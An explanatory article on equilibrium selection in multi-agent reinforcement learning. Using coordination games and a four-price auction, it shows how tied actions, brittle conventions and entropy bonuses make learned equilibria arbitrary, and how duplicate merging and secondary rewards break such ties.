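# Equilibrium selection in multi-agent learning: arbitrary behaviour and brittle equilibria

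## Games, equilibria and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once in a shared environment, each improving by trial and error on its own reward. Researchers have applied it to board games, poker, warehouse robots and self-driving cars, and have used it to study auctions and markets. What one agent should do depends on what the others do, so an agent usually has no single best behaviour. The natural stopping point is an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no agent would do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Many games have several equilibria, some have infinitely many, and they can differ greatly in how much each agent gets. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which equilibrium the agents should settle on and which one they will reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a book on this problem in 1988,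 with rational players in mind. The problem arises again with learning agents, because training leads them to some outcome even if nobody has decided which one it should be.

### Games and equilibria

A game specifies a set of agents, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, use a small coordination game in which two agents choose between A and B and earn 10 each if they match:

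| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

A policy (game theorists say "strategy") is a rule that gives an agent's action, or probabilities of actions, in every situation it can distinguish. This game has only one situation, so a policy is a probability of playing A. A pure policy picks one action in each situation, and a mixed policy randomises. A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest payoff, given the other agents' policies. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1's best response is A, which gives it a payoff of 10, while B gives it 0.

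A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Let U<sub>i</sub>(π) be agent i's expected payoff when the agents follow the policies π, and let π<sub>−i</sub> be the policies of every agent except i. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if U<sub>i</sub>(π′<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) ≤ U<sub>i</sub>(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′<sub>i</sub>. To check this, we take each agent in turn, hold the other agents' policies fixed, and test whether the agent's best response earns more than its current policy.

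The coordination game has three equilibria: both agents play A, both play B, or both toss a fair coin. Each agent receives 10 in the first two and an average of 5 in the third. Against a partner who tosses a coin, A, B and any mixture of them all give an average of 5, so an agent neither gains nor loses by changing its policy. An equilibrium is strict if every agent would lose by any change to its own policy. Both pure equilibria of this game are strict, because an agent that deviates drops from 10 to 0. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because an agent in equilibrium randomises only between actions that give it the same average payoff. Some games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If neither player randomises, one of them can always gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to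 randomise. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed policies are allowed.

Most games of practical interest run over many steps. A policy must then cover both the situations that arise when all agents follow their policies (on-path) and those that do not (off-path). Long games also tend to have far more equilibria. A family of results known as folk theorems covers agents who interact indefinitely and care enough about the future. Roughly, any achievable set of payoffs can then arise in some equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. Agents keep to such an equilibrium because the others would punish them for deviating.

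Agents may also know different things. A bidder in an auction knows what a licence is worth to itself but can only guess what it is worth to a rival. In 1967, Harsanyi modelled this by giving each agent a randomly drawn "type" at the start, which only that agent sees. The result is usually called a Bayesian game, the term used by Huh and Mohapatra (2023) in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. A policy then specifies what to do for each type, and in equilibrium each agent does as well as it can on average over the others' possible types. Leaving out private information can badly distort the results. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) trained agents to bid in simulated auctions for radio spectrum. When every bidder knew the others' values exactly, the auctions often ended in a single round.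 When each bidder had several possible types, bidding typically lasted several rounds, and weak types sometimes imitated strong ones to get a better deal.

### How independent learners update

An independent learner learns from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A programmer can therefore take any single-agent algorithm and run one copy per agent. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), this approach is sound exactly while the other agents' policies are fixed, and it fails when all the agents are learning, as they normally are during training. Each agent's environment then changes as the others update their policies.

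**Q-learning** keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each situation s and action a, of the total reward that will follow. After each step the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The agent mostly plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. In the coordination game there is no next situation, so the estimate moves towards the reward. Suppose both agents start with all estimates at zero and α = 0.1. Until they first match, every reward is zero and they have no basis for preferring either action. If they first match on A, both estimates for A rise to 1 while those for B stay at zero, and both agents then prefer A. This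 chance first match determines the equilibrium unless both agents happen to try B on the same step, which is rare.

**Policy gradient** methods adjust the policy directly instead of using the table. The agent plays, records its payoff, and shifts probability towards the actions that went well. Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 play A. Agent 1's expected payoff is 10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)], and its slope in p is 10(2q − 1). Agent 1 therefore learns to play A more often when q is above one half and less often when q is below it. Two agents that both start slightly above one half end up always playing A, and two that start slightly below end up always playing B. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version that runs on neural networks, penalises large changes in the policy and usually adds an entropy bonus, a training reward for keeping action probabilities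 spread out. Researchers have proved that methods in this family converge once they are close to a stable equilibrium. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that this leaves open which equilibrium the methods get close to.

An agent using **regret minimisation** tracks its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have earned so far by always playing that action than it actually earned. In regret matching, the simplest version, the agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. Suppose agent 1 opens with A and agent 2 with B. Each would have earned 10 by playing the other action, so both switch and again fail to match. Each now has a regret of 10 for both actions and picks between them with equal probability. If both pick A, the regret for B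 falls to zero for each agent, and they play A from then on.

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which extends the idea to long games with hidden information, such as poker. CFR keeps a separate tally of regrets for each situation an agent can distinguish, and weights each situation as though the agent had been trying to reach it. Keeping all the local regrets low keeps the overall regret low, so two copies playing each other can compute a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. This guarantee applies to the average policy over the whole run, which is why users of CFR analyse the average rather than the last version. The guarantee is weaker in games that are not zero-sum. In a one-shot game like the one above, no-regret learning guarantees only that no agent could have improved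 on the overall record of joint play by committing to a single action throughout, and such a record need not be a Nash equilibrium.

CFR is an independent learner only in a loose sense, since it uses a model of the game to work out how well an untried action would have done. But it covers the game much more evenly than policy gradients, which learn only from the paths the agents happen to play. d'Eon and colleagues warn that policy gradients can spend most of their training effort on a small fraction of a large game. Plain CFR visits every situation on every pass, which soon becomes too slow, so d'Eon and colleagues used a variant that samples.

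None of the three is guaranteed to converge in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2003 experiment by Hu and Wellman on small grid games. In a game whose equilibrium values were unique, independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials, against 100% for Nash-Q, a variant in which the agents compute an equilibrium at each step and update towards its value. In a game with three sets of equilibrium values, Nash-Q's success rate fell to between 68 and 90%. The survey attributes this to the fact that agents can update towards different equilibria and drive their estimates apart. Multiple equilibria can therefore make convergence less reliable even for an algorithm built to find them, and whether the equilibrium it finds is sensible is a separate question.

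### Why two-player zero-sum games escape the problem

In a two-player zero-sum game one agent's gain is the other's loss, so a single number u(p, q) describes the result. Agent 1, playing policy p, wants it high, and agent 2, playing q, wants it low. Suppose (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both Nash equilibria. Then

u(p, q) ≤ u(p, q′) ≤ u(p′, q′).

The first step holds because q is agent 2's best reply to p, so switching to q′ cannot lower agent 1's payoff. The second holds because p′ is agent 1's best reply to q′, so p cannot do better against q′. Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives u(p′, q′) ≤ u(p′, q) ≤ u(p, q), so all four payoffs are equal. Agent 1 therefore loses nothing if it plays its strategy from one equilibrium and its opponent plays a strategy from another. Playing p also guarantees agent 1 at least this payoff against any opponent, because q is the most damaging reply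 to p.

This is a large part of why self-play, in which agents learn by playing against themselves or one another, produced such strong players of Go, shogi and Stratego, because what they learned held up against opponents from outside the training run. It also makes progress easy to measure, since the amount a perfect opponent could win from a policy (its exploitability) measures how far the policy is from that floor. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared algorithms on this measure over more than 7,000 training runs in five large games and found that deep-learning methods derived from CFR and its relatives did not outperform generic policy gradients. This comparison makes sense because all policies with zero exploitability do equally well in the worst case. But two equilibria of a zero-sum game can still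 differ in how long play lasts, or in how much they win from a weak opponent.

With a third player, the property can fail even if the payoffs still sum to zero. *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* proves this for a class of multiplayer games similar enough to the two-player case that linear programming still finds equilibria efficiently. In these games, equilibrium payoffs need not be unique, and strategies taken from different equilibria need not form an equilibrium together. Without the zero-sum condition, the property can fail with only two players. In the coordination game, if one agent plays A from one equilibrium and the other plays B from the other, both get nothing, although their interests coincide completely. Such mismatches are common in cooperative games.

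Auctions have the same structure, with some rivalry. If two bidders each want one of two identical licences, they can split them either way and pay little. But if they follow different splits, they bid against each other for the same licence and the seller receives a higher price. Markets can have a huge number of equilibria because firms interact repeatedly and the folk theorems apply. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that for one family of learning rules, which equilibrium survives in the long run depends on how each agent's exploration rate responds to its payoff. An engineer who sets that rate is therefore choosing among market outcomes, possibly without knowing it.

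### Two faults in learned equilibria

d'Eon and colleagues named two ways in which a learned equilibrium can mislead, and set them side by side as hazards of using trained agents to study auctions.

One is arbitrary behaviour where several actions give an agent the same payoff. Their example is a bidder facing an opponent so strong that the bidder will lose whatever it does. Suppose the price of one licence rises from 1, the weak bidder values it at 3, and the strong bidder will stay in until 10. The weak bidder earns zero whether it quits at 1 or at 3, so which it learns to do depends on chance in the training run, but the seller's revenue is three times as high if it quits at 3. Actions are aliased when they are distinct but worth the same to the agent, given how the others play.

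The other fault is the brittle equilibrium, which breaks down after small mistakes or a change of partner. Train two pairs of agents on the coordination game, and let one pair settle on A and the other on B. Each pair scores a perfect 10. Swap partners and everyone scores 0. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained through self-play have come close to perfect scores with their own partners and then failed to get a single point with agents from other runs. (A remedy that d'Eon and colleagues recommend is to have agents tremble in training, that is, occasionally play an action at random.)

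In a strict equilibrium, every alternative action gives an agent a lower payoff, so the first fault cannot arise. Both pure equilibria of the coordination game are strict, but agents still fail when their partners are swapped, because they rely on conventions that only their training partners share. Breaking every tie in a game therefore does not fix this second fault.

### Predicting and building

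How much arbitrary behaviour or a brittle equilibrium matters depends on what the training is for. Garrido-Merchán observes that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a prediction, a state in which an account of rational agents is consistent, whereas reinforcement learning researchers treat it as a target for an algorithm to reach. Advice that suits users who want a prediction can therefore be wrong for users who want a target, and vice versa.

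The analyst wants to predict how real participants will behave, for instance whether a new auction rule will raise revenue. The trained agents stand in for those participants, and nobody will deploy them; d'Eon and colleagues say they expect no company to hand a billion-dollar auction to an autonomous bidder. An aliased action is a serious problem here because the weak bidder's arbitrary choice affects the revenue forecast. A forecast based on a brittle equilibrium may describe an outcome that real rivals could reach only by colluding illegally. The analyst can, however, accept several plausible equilibria and should then report a range of forecasts.

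The builder will release the agents themselves, to play with people or with software that somebody else trained. A range is no use to the builder, since the agent has to choose an action. No learning method is a safe default either. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2012 study that tested several algorithms against one another in many small games and found no clear winner. Brittleness is the obvious danger for the builder, but ties can hurt too, because actions that do equally well against the opponents met in training may not do equally well against new ones. The weak bidder in the example could just as well have learned to stay in until 5, above its own value of 3, since the strong bidder always outbid it. Against a new opponent who quits at 4, it would win the licence and lose money.

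## Why actions with the same result make learned behaviour arbitrary

A learning agent chooses between actions by comparing the payoffs it gets from them. When two actions give it the same payoff, its choice depends on incidental details, such as a starting value, random noise, or the order in which a programmer listed the actions. The weak bidder that loses whatever it does is in this position, which is easiest to see in an auction with a few fixed prices.

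A seller offers one licence at 10, then at 20, 30 and 40. At each price both bidders say "stay" or "drop". A bidder that stays alone wins and pays the posted price. If both stay, the price rises, and if both drop, the licence goes unsold. The strong bidder values the licence at 100 and always stays. The weak bidder values it at 40 and must drop at 40 if it has not done so before. It earns 0 whenever it drops, while the seller receives 10, 20, 30 or 40 depending on when. All four endings are Nash equilibria, because the weak bidder cannot gain by changing its timing and the strong bidder, who clears between 60 and 90, would get nothing by dropping. (The auction is invented, and the figures computed from it below are the author's own calculations, not published results.)

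### Three kinds of tie

Some ties make no difference to anyone. Suppose the software gives the weak bidder two buttons that both mean "stay". The price, the winner and the payoffs are the same whichever button it presses. Such ties can also arise unplanned. In the auctions that d'Eon and colleagues simulated, a bidder trying to drop one licence of a product often got the same result as if it had tried to drop all of them, because demand had already fallen to the level of supply and the rules did not let it fall further.

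The tie between "stay" and "drop" is harmful because it is a tie only for the weak bidder. The strong bidder makes 90 if the weak one drops at once and 60 if it holds out to 40, and the seller gets the difference. Economists call an auction "bossy" if a bidder can change what others get at no cost to itself. Pycia and Raghavan (2022), in *Non-bossiness and First-Price Auctions*, give the second-price auction as an example. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a loser can raise its bid a little, still lose, still pay nothing, and cost the winner money. They argue that the large online advertising exchanges switched to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2019 because bidders suspected others of manipulating prices in this way. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. A loser can still choose among many losing bids, but as long as the others' bids stay fixed,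 its choice changes nothing for anyone.

Ties are not harmful in games that satisfy what game theorists call "transference of decisionmaker indifference". In these games, whenever one player is indifferent between two strategies given what the others play, all the other players are indifferent too. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) notes that strictly competitive games have this property. Two-player zero-sum games are the familiar example, because if one player's payoff stays the same, so does the other's.

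Adding a third player is enough to bring harmful ties back, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied a poker game with four cards, one card per player and a single one-chip bet. In every equilibrium of the family they found, player 2 loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. But by betting more often on a weak card, up to a quarter of the time, player 2 can move as much as 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3, which raises player 1's loss by up to half. They found the family by examining the solutions that a sampling version of CFR produced from different random seeds.

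A tie can also be conditional, meaning that it holds only while the other players keep their current strategies. "Stay" and "drop" are worth the same at a price of 10 only because the strong bidder never drops. If the strong bidder dropped by mistake in 1% of rounds, a weak bidder that stayed until 40 would earn about 0.6 per auction on average, while one that dropped at 10 would still earn nothing. The weak bidder's tie is therefore conditional as well as harmful. Not every tie is conditional. If the weak bidder were allowed to stay at 40, "stay" and "drop" would be worth the same there whatever the strong bidder did, because buying a licence worth 40 for 40 leaves no profit.

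Conditional ties are a particular problem in training because the others' play is not fixed at the start. While a strong bidder is still learning, it sometimes drops, and the weak bidder can learn from those cases. Once the strong bidder stays every time, the weak bidder no longer gets that information and is left with whatever policy it had learned by then.

### What each learning method does with the tie

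If the strong bidder always stays and a weak bidder using Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, the weak bidder's rewards are all zero and its estimates never change. The outcome then depends entirely on how the code breaks ties. Many numerical libraries return the first of several equal maxima, so apart from exploratory moves, the seller receives 10 in every run if the programmer listed "drop" first and 40 if the programmer listed "stay" first.

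Unequal starting values can also determine which of two equally good actions an agent learns. Suppose that dropping and staying at 30 both pay 0, but the agent's estimate starts at +1 for dropping and −1 for staying. Each time the agent drops, or experiments with staying, its estimate for that action moves towards 0 without passing it. The estimate for dropping therefore stays higher, and the agent goes on dropping at 30 for as long as training lasts. With the starting values swapped, it would go on staying. Starting values also matter in auctions where the actions are not exactly tied. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that high initial estimates allowed Q-learning bidders to settle on collusive low prices, while lower ones led to prices closer to equilibrium.

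When a neural network stores the estimates, the choice between tied actions may keep changing during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical deep Q-learning set-up on Atari games, the highest-valued action changed in a large fraction of situations within a handful of updates. They thought the most likely cause was noisy updates to the network. An update for one situation also shifts the network's outputs for others. Their experiments did not isolate ties, but when actions are tied, even a tiny shift is enough to change which one is chosen.

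Choosing at random between tied actions can lead to worse decisions earlier in the game. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for a single agent whose rewards are lists of three numbers. The utility of a list is twice the first number minus the product of the other two. After a good first move, the agent can reach (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), which both have a utility of 9. If it picks between them at random, its estimate for the first move becomes their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. It then prefers a different first move with a utility of 7. A fixed tie rule reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Something similar can happen between agents. Suppose the strong bidder could skip this auction and buy an equivalent licence elsewhere for 22. Whether it should do so depends on the average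 price the weak bidder's arbitrary policy would make it pay.

A policy gradient agent gets no signal from the tie at all. In the basic version that Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, analyse, each action a has a score θ(a), and its probability π(a) is proportional to e<sup>θ(a)</sup>. After playing action a and receiving reward R, the agent updates the scores with a learning rate η:

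θ(a) ← θ(a) + η(1 − π(a))R, and θ(b) ← θ(b) − ηπ(b)R for every other action b.

For the weak bidder R is always 0, so the policy never changes. Suppose instead that the seller paid every bidder a fee of 1 for taking part. Let p be the probability of dropping. The score for "drop" rises by η(1 − p) when the agent drops and falls by ηp when it stays. The average change is η[p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0, but the individual changes are not zero, so the policy drifts randomly, and two runs with different seeds drift to different policies. Practical implementations subtract an estimate of the average reward, which reduces the drift. But many versions of PPO then rescale what remains to a standard size in each batch, which magnifies the noise where the true differences are zero. Mei and colleagues prove that the basic method converges to the best action, but their proof assumes that no two actions have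 the same average reward.

Regret matching depends on its history. If the strong bidder has always stayed, the weak bidder has no regrets and by the usual convention picks between "stay" and "drop" with equal probability. Suppose instead that both bidders dropped at 10 in the first auction. By staying, the weak bidder would have won a licence worth 40 for 10, so its regret at that price is 30 for "stay" and 0 for "drop". If the strong bidder never drops again, these numbers never change. The weak bidder then stays at 10 in every later auction and still randomises at 20 and 30, which gives the seller 27.5 on average. Randomising at every price would give 18.75, so one accident in the first auction has raised long-run revenue by nearly half.

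Losing bidders behave similarly in published work on second-price auctions, where the loser's bid sets the price, as the weak bidder's exit does here. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated two bidders with values of 1 and 0.5. Both used multiplicative weights, a regret-minimising method that scales the probability of each bid up or down according to how well that bid would have done. Game theory usually predicts that both bid their true values and the winner pays 0.5. The winner instead paid about 0.27 on average, because the loser's bids stayed spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5. An even spread would give an average of 0.25. They also prove that the spread never disappears, however many auctions the agents play. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) states more generally that any mixture of such low-revenue equilibria is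 consistent with regret minimisation.

Whether the loser ends up bidding its true value can depend on how fast its rival learns. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the winner learns at least as fast as the loser, the loser's average bid stays permanently below its value. If the loser learns faster, by a factor that grows with the number of auctions, it converges to bidding its value in a second-price auction, because the winner keeps bidding low long enough for the loser to learn that bidding its full value is profitable. The learning rates therefore affect the seller's revenue, even though they don't change the bidders' values or the auction's rules. An analyst who tuned the rates for speed could easily mistake this effect for a property of the auction.

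### How entropy bonuses break the tie

An entropy bonus breaks the tie in a predictable way. Because the payoffs are equal, even a tiny bonus determines the final policy, and the size of the bonus affects only how fast the agent reaches it.

The result depends on how the programmer applies it. PPO normally adds the entropy of the agent's choice in each situation it visits, without counting the entropy that later choices will add. Each choice is then as random as possible on its own, and the weak bidder drops with probability one half at 10, at 20 and at 30. The chances of the four endings are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and expected revenue is

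10 × 1/2 + 20 × 1/4 + 30 × 1/8 + 40 × 1/8 = 18.75.

Other methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), add entropy to the reward and maximise the total over the whole auction. Staying at 10 then has an advantage, because the choices that follow add entropy. The total is highest when all four endings are equally likely, which means dropping with probability 1/4 at 10, 1/3 at 20 and 1/2 at 30. Expected revenue is then 25, or between 18.75 and 25 if the method discounts later entropy. Without discounting, switching from the previous method to this one would raise expected revenue by a third with no change to the auction or the bidders.

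Harmless duplicates now stop being harmless. Give the weak bidder two "stay" buttons at each of the first three prices, and both kinds of bonus count them as separate actions:

| Entropy bonus | "Stay" buttons | Ends at 10 | Ends at 20 | Ends at 30 | Ends at 40 | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round by round | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 18.75 |
| Round by round | 2 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/27 | 24.07 |
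| Whole auction | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 25.00 |
| Whole auction | 2 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 | 32.67 |

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor identified this problem for single agents in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers use entropy bonuses partly to make agents explore. If many actions lead to the same place, an agent that spreads its actions evenly will visit that place too often. The paper proposed rewarding transition entropy, which is the entropy of the next situation, s′, instead of the entropy of the action. For an action a in situation s, the bonus becomes the average of −log P(s′ | s, π), where P(s′ | s, π) is the overall probability of reaching s′ under the agent's policy. This bonus has two parts. The first is the randomness of the environment, which the agent cannot control. The second measures how far the results of action a differ from the agent's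 average result, and it is low for redundant actions.

If the environment is deterministic, the first part is zero and the bonus is −log[π(a | s) + η(s, a)], where η(s, a) is the total probability of the other actions that lead to the same next situation. (This η is not the learning rate above.) The ordinary entropy bonus is −log π(a | s), so the only change is that the new bonus adds together the probabilities of duplicate actions. With two "stay" buttons, it would bring the whole-auction figure back from 32.67 to 25.

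Computing η directly would require a model of what every action does. Baram and colleagues avoid this by training a network to predict which action the agent took from the situations before and after the move. If several actions are plausible, they are redundant. They use this network in two algorithms. MinRed SAC replaces the usual entropy bonus with the part of transition entropy that measures redundancy. MinRed Q-learning copies each experience to all the actions that could have produced it, so the agent in effect explores them as a group.

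One test of MinRed SAC used a grid of four rooms, with the start in the bottom right corner and the goal in the top left. The agent could move up, left, down or right, but "right" appeared n times in the list of actions. With 35 copies, an agent choosing evenly from the list would move right about 92% of the time. As n grew, ordinary SAC stayed near the start, while MinRed SAC reached the goal. The Atari experiments mostly enlarged the action set to include every sequence of two moves. The larger set did not help an ordinary deep Q-learner in several of the games, while the MinRed version did better. In simulated robot control, the method helped considerably when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent, so redundancy seems to matter most where exploration is hard.

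Later work has mostly looked for other ways to find and remove duplicate actions. *No Prior Mask* (2023) learns which actions are redundant before the agent sees any rewards, so the same filter can work for several tasks. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) filters out actions whose estimated effect falls below a threshold. The same kind of miscounting affects GFlowNets, models that build objects such as graphs step by step and should produce each one in proportion to its reward. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) describes a test with 112 possible graphs, all with the same reward. The standard method produced some graphs more often than others because more sequences of actions led to them. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions made the output uniform.

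All of this applies to actions that have the same effect on the world. The weak bidder's "stay" and "drop" lead to different next situations, so transition entropy correctly treats them as different. Removing duplicates still leaves the auction with four endings that are equally good for the weak bidder, and the bonus still leads to an average revenue of 25 for no economic reason. Merging actions therefore cannot break the harmful kind of tie. Breaking it requires something that makes the weak bidder prefer one ending, such as a small secondary reward.

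### Detecting aliased actions

NashConv, the usual test of convergence, cannot detect these ties. It is the sum over agents of what each could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero at all four endings and for every mixture of them.

The most direct way to check for ties is to compare action values. With the other agents' trained policies held fixed, the experimenter estimates what each action earns the agent in each situation that matters, looks for differences smaller than the estimation error, and records how each tied action affects everyone else. At a price of 10 the weak bidder's two values are both 0, but the seller's revenue is 10 after "drop" and at least 20 after "stay", so the tie is harmful. Repeating the comparison with opponents who make occasional mistakes shows whether the tie is conditional. The values should come from fresh simulations, because a Q-learner's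 own estimates may still depend on their starting values, and a neural network's may be too noisy to distinguish a tie from a small difference.

Comparing training runs takes less work. d'Eon and colleagues recommend running a learning algorithm with several random seeds to find multiple equilibria, and the same runs can reveal ties. If the weak bidder earns 0 in every run while revenue ranges from 10 to 40, aliasing is the likely cause. However, pairs of agents that settle on different conventions in the coordination game also earn the same payoffs and play differently, although neither pair faces a tie. Action values distinguish the two cases, because an agent that alone abandons its pair's convention earns less, while the weak bidder loses nothing by switching. Matching results across seeds do not rule out a tie, since a Q-learner whose code always picks the first of two equal actions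 can produce the same revenue in every run. Reordering the list of actions is a quick way to detect this.

Entropy during training gives a third sign. It must fall to zero when agents converge to a pure equilibrium, as d'Eon and colleagues point out, so if it levels off above zero in a few situations, the actions there may be tied. Under a round-by-round bonus, a tie between two actions holds entropy at one bit, the entropy of a fair coin. A mixed equilibrium also keeps entropy above zero and makes the agent indifferent between the actions it mixes, so equal action values do not distinguish it from a tie. The two cases differ in how the opponent responds when the agent changes its probabilities. In matching pennies, a player who starts to favour heads gives its opponent a reason to change its own play, whereas the strong bidder should still stay when a weak bidder starts to favour dropping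 early.

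## How to break ties between equivalent actions

The programmer can merge two actions that have the same consequences for every agent, but needs a secondary reward to break a harmful tie such as the weak bidder's. Duplicate actions also cause trouble after training, because some standard methods of choosing among equilibria give a different answer when an action is listed twice.

### Merging actions that are identical for everyone

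Two actions are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes any agent's payoff, whatever the others do. In symbols, actions a and b of one agent are duplicates if u<sub>j</sub>(a, c) = u<sub>j</sub>(b, c) for every agent j and every combination c of the other agents' actions. Game theorists apply the same test to whole policies. They list every pure policy with its payoffs and keep one from each group of duplicates, which gives the reduced form of the game. (A stricter version also deletes any policy that is equivalent to a mixture of others, such as a "toss a coin" button in matching pennies.)

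In the four-price auction, the weak bidder chooses between "stay" and "drop" at 10, 20 and 30, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure policies. Four of them drop at 10 and differ only in what the bidder would do at prices it never reaches. Two drop at 20, one drops at 30 and one stays until 40. The reduced form merges policies that end the same way, which leaves four. The choice between the full and reduced forms affects any method that starts by treating all policies as equally likely. Equal weights on the eight policies give an expected revenue of 18.75, the same as the round-by-round entropy bonus, and equal weights on the four give 25, the same as the whole-auction bonus.

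Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, try to pick a single equilibrium for every game. Before comparing equilibria, they simplify the game, in part by removing duplicate actions. Otherwise, their answer could depend on how many copies of an action the game contains. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, list three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing. One is invariance, which requires the solution to depend only on the game's reduced form, so adding or deleting duplicates must not change it.

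Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, extend the requirement to other additions that should not matter, such as an extra player whose choices are irrelevant to the rest. They compare a violation to a framing effect, where people react differently to the same information because someone has presented it differently. But it is not always obvious which additions are irrelevant. They discuss this game, which comes from Kohlberg and Mertens:

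| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose first that the row agent has only Top. The column agent gets 2 whether it plays Left or Right, but its choice determines whether the row agent gets 3 or 2. This is a harmful tie, and any choice by the column agent is an equilibrium. Now add Bottom, which always gives the row agent less than Top. If the row agent played Bottom, the column agent would get 1 from Left and 0 from Right. Right is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than Left and sometimes worse. A rule that excludes weakly dominated policies selects Left because of an action that a sensible row agent never plays.

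The strong bidder's option to drop out has the same effect in the auction. If the strong bidder is an agent that could drop out, the weaker bidder's policy of staying in until 40 weakly dominates leaving earlier, so a rule against dominated policies selects a revenue of 40. If the modeller replaces the strong bidder with a script that always stays, no exit price dominates another, and the rule no longer selects a particular revenue.

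Govindan and Wilson prove that their axioms narrow the choice to a small class of robust outcomes, but only for games with generic payoffs, which have finitely many equilibrium outcomes. Their proof doesn't cover the auction, which has infinitely many because the weak bidder can mix its four exits in any proportions. Auctions often have this problem because losing usually pays exactly zero, however the bidder loses.

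In training, the programmer can merge equivalent actions by editing the environment, for example by removing one of two buttons that both mean "stay". The programmer should first check whether other agents can see which button an agent pressed. If they can, they may learn to respond differently to each, and agents can then use the buttons to send signals. Some actions are equivalent only in certain situations. In auctions simulated by d'Eon and colleagues, a bid to drop one licence was sometimes equivalent to a bid to drop all of them. Merging those bids would have removed a real choice in the other cases, so the researchers added a secondary reward instead.

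### Adding a secondary reward

A secondary reward is a small extra reward or penalty that the programmer adds in training to break ties. Suppose the weak bidder pays a fee of 0.1 for each price at which it stays. If the strong bidder always stays, the weak bidder gets 0 if it drops at 10 and −0.1, −0.2 or −0.3 if it drops later. Dropping at 10 is then its only best response, so the seller receives 10.

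The fee changes the game, so an equilibrium of the altered game may not be an equilibrium of the original one. But the possible error has a simple bound. Let U<sub>i</sub>(π) be agent i's expected payoff in the original game and S<sub>i</sub>(π) its expected total secondary reward. Suppose that S<sub>i</sub> can change the agent's total by at most h, in the sense that its highest and lowest possible values differ by no more than h. If π is an equilibrium of the altered game, then for every alternative policy π′<sub>i</sub>

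U<sub>i</sub>(π′<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) + S<sub>i</sub>(π′<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) ≤ U<sub>i</sub>(π) + S<sub>i</sub>(π).

Moving the terms around gives

U<sub>i</sub>(π′<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − U<sub>i</sub>(π) ≤ S<sub>i</sub>(π) − S<sub>i</sub>(π′<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) ≤ h.

The left-hand side is what the agent would gain by switching in the original game, so no agent can gain more than h. With n agents, NashConv is at most nh. If training stops while an agent could still gain ε in the altered game, that agent's bound becomes h + ε.

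The value of h covers the whole game, not a single round, so it is easy to underestimate. d'Eon and colleagues gave each bidder a penalty between 0 and 1 per round, so h could reach 10 over ten rounds. If a reward can add or subtract up to 1 in total, h is 2.

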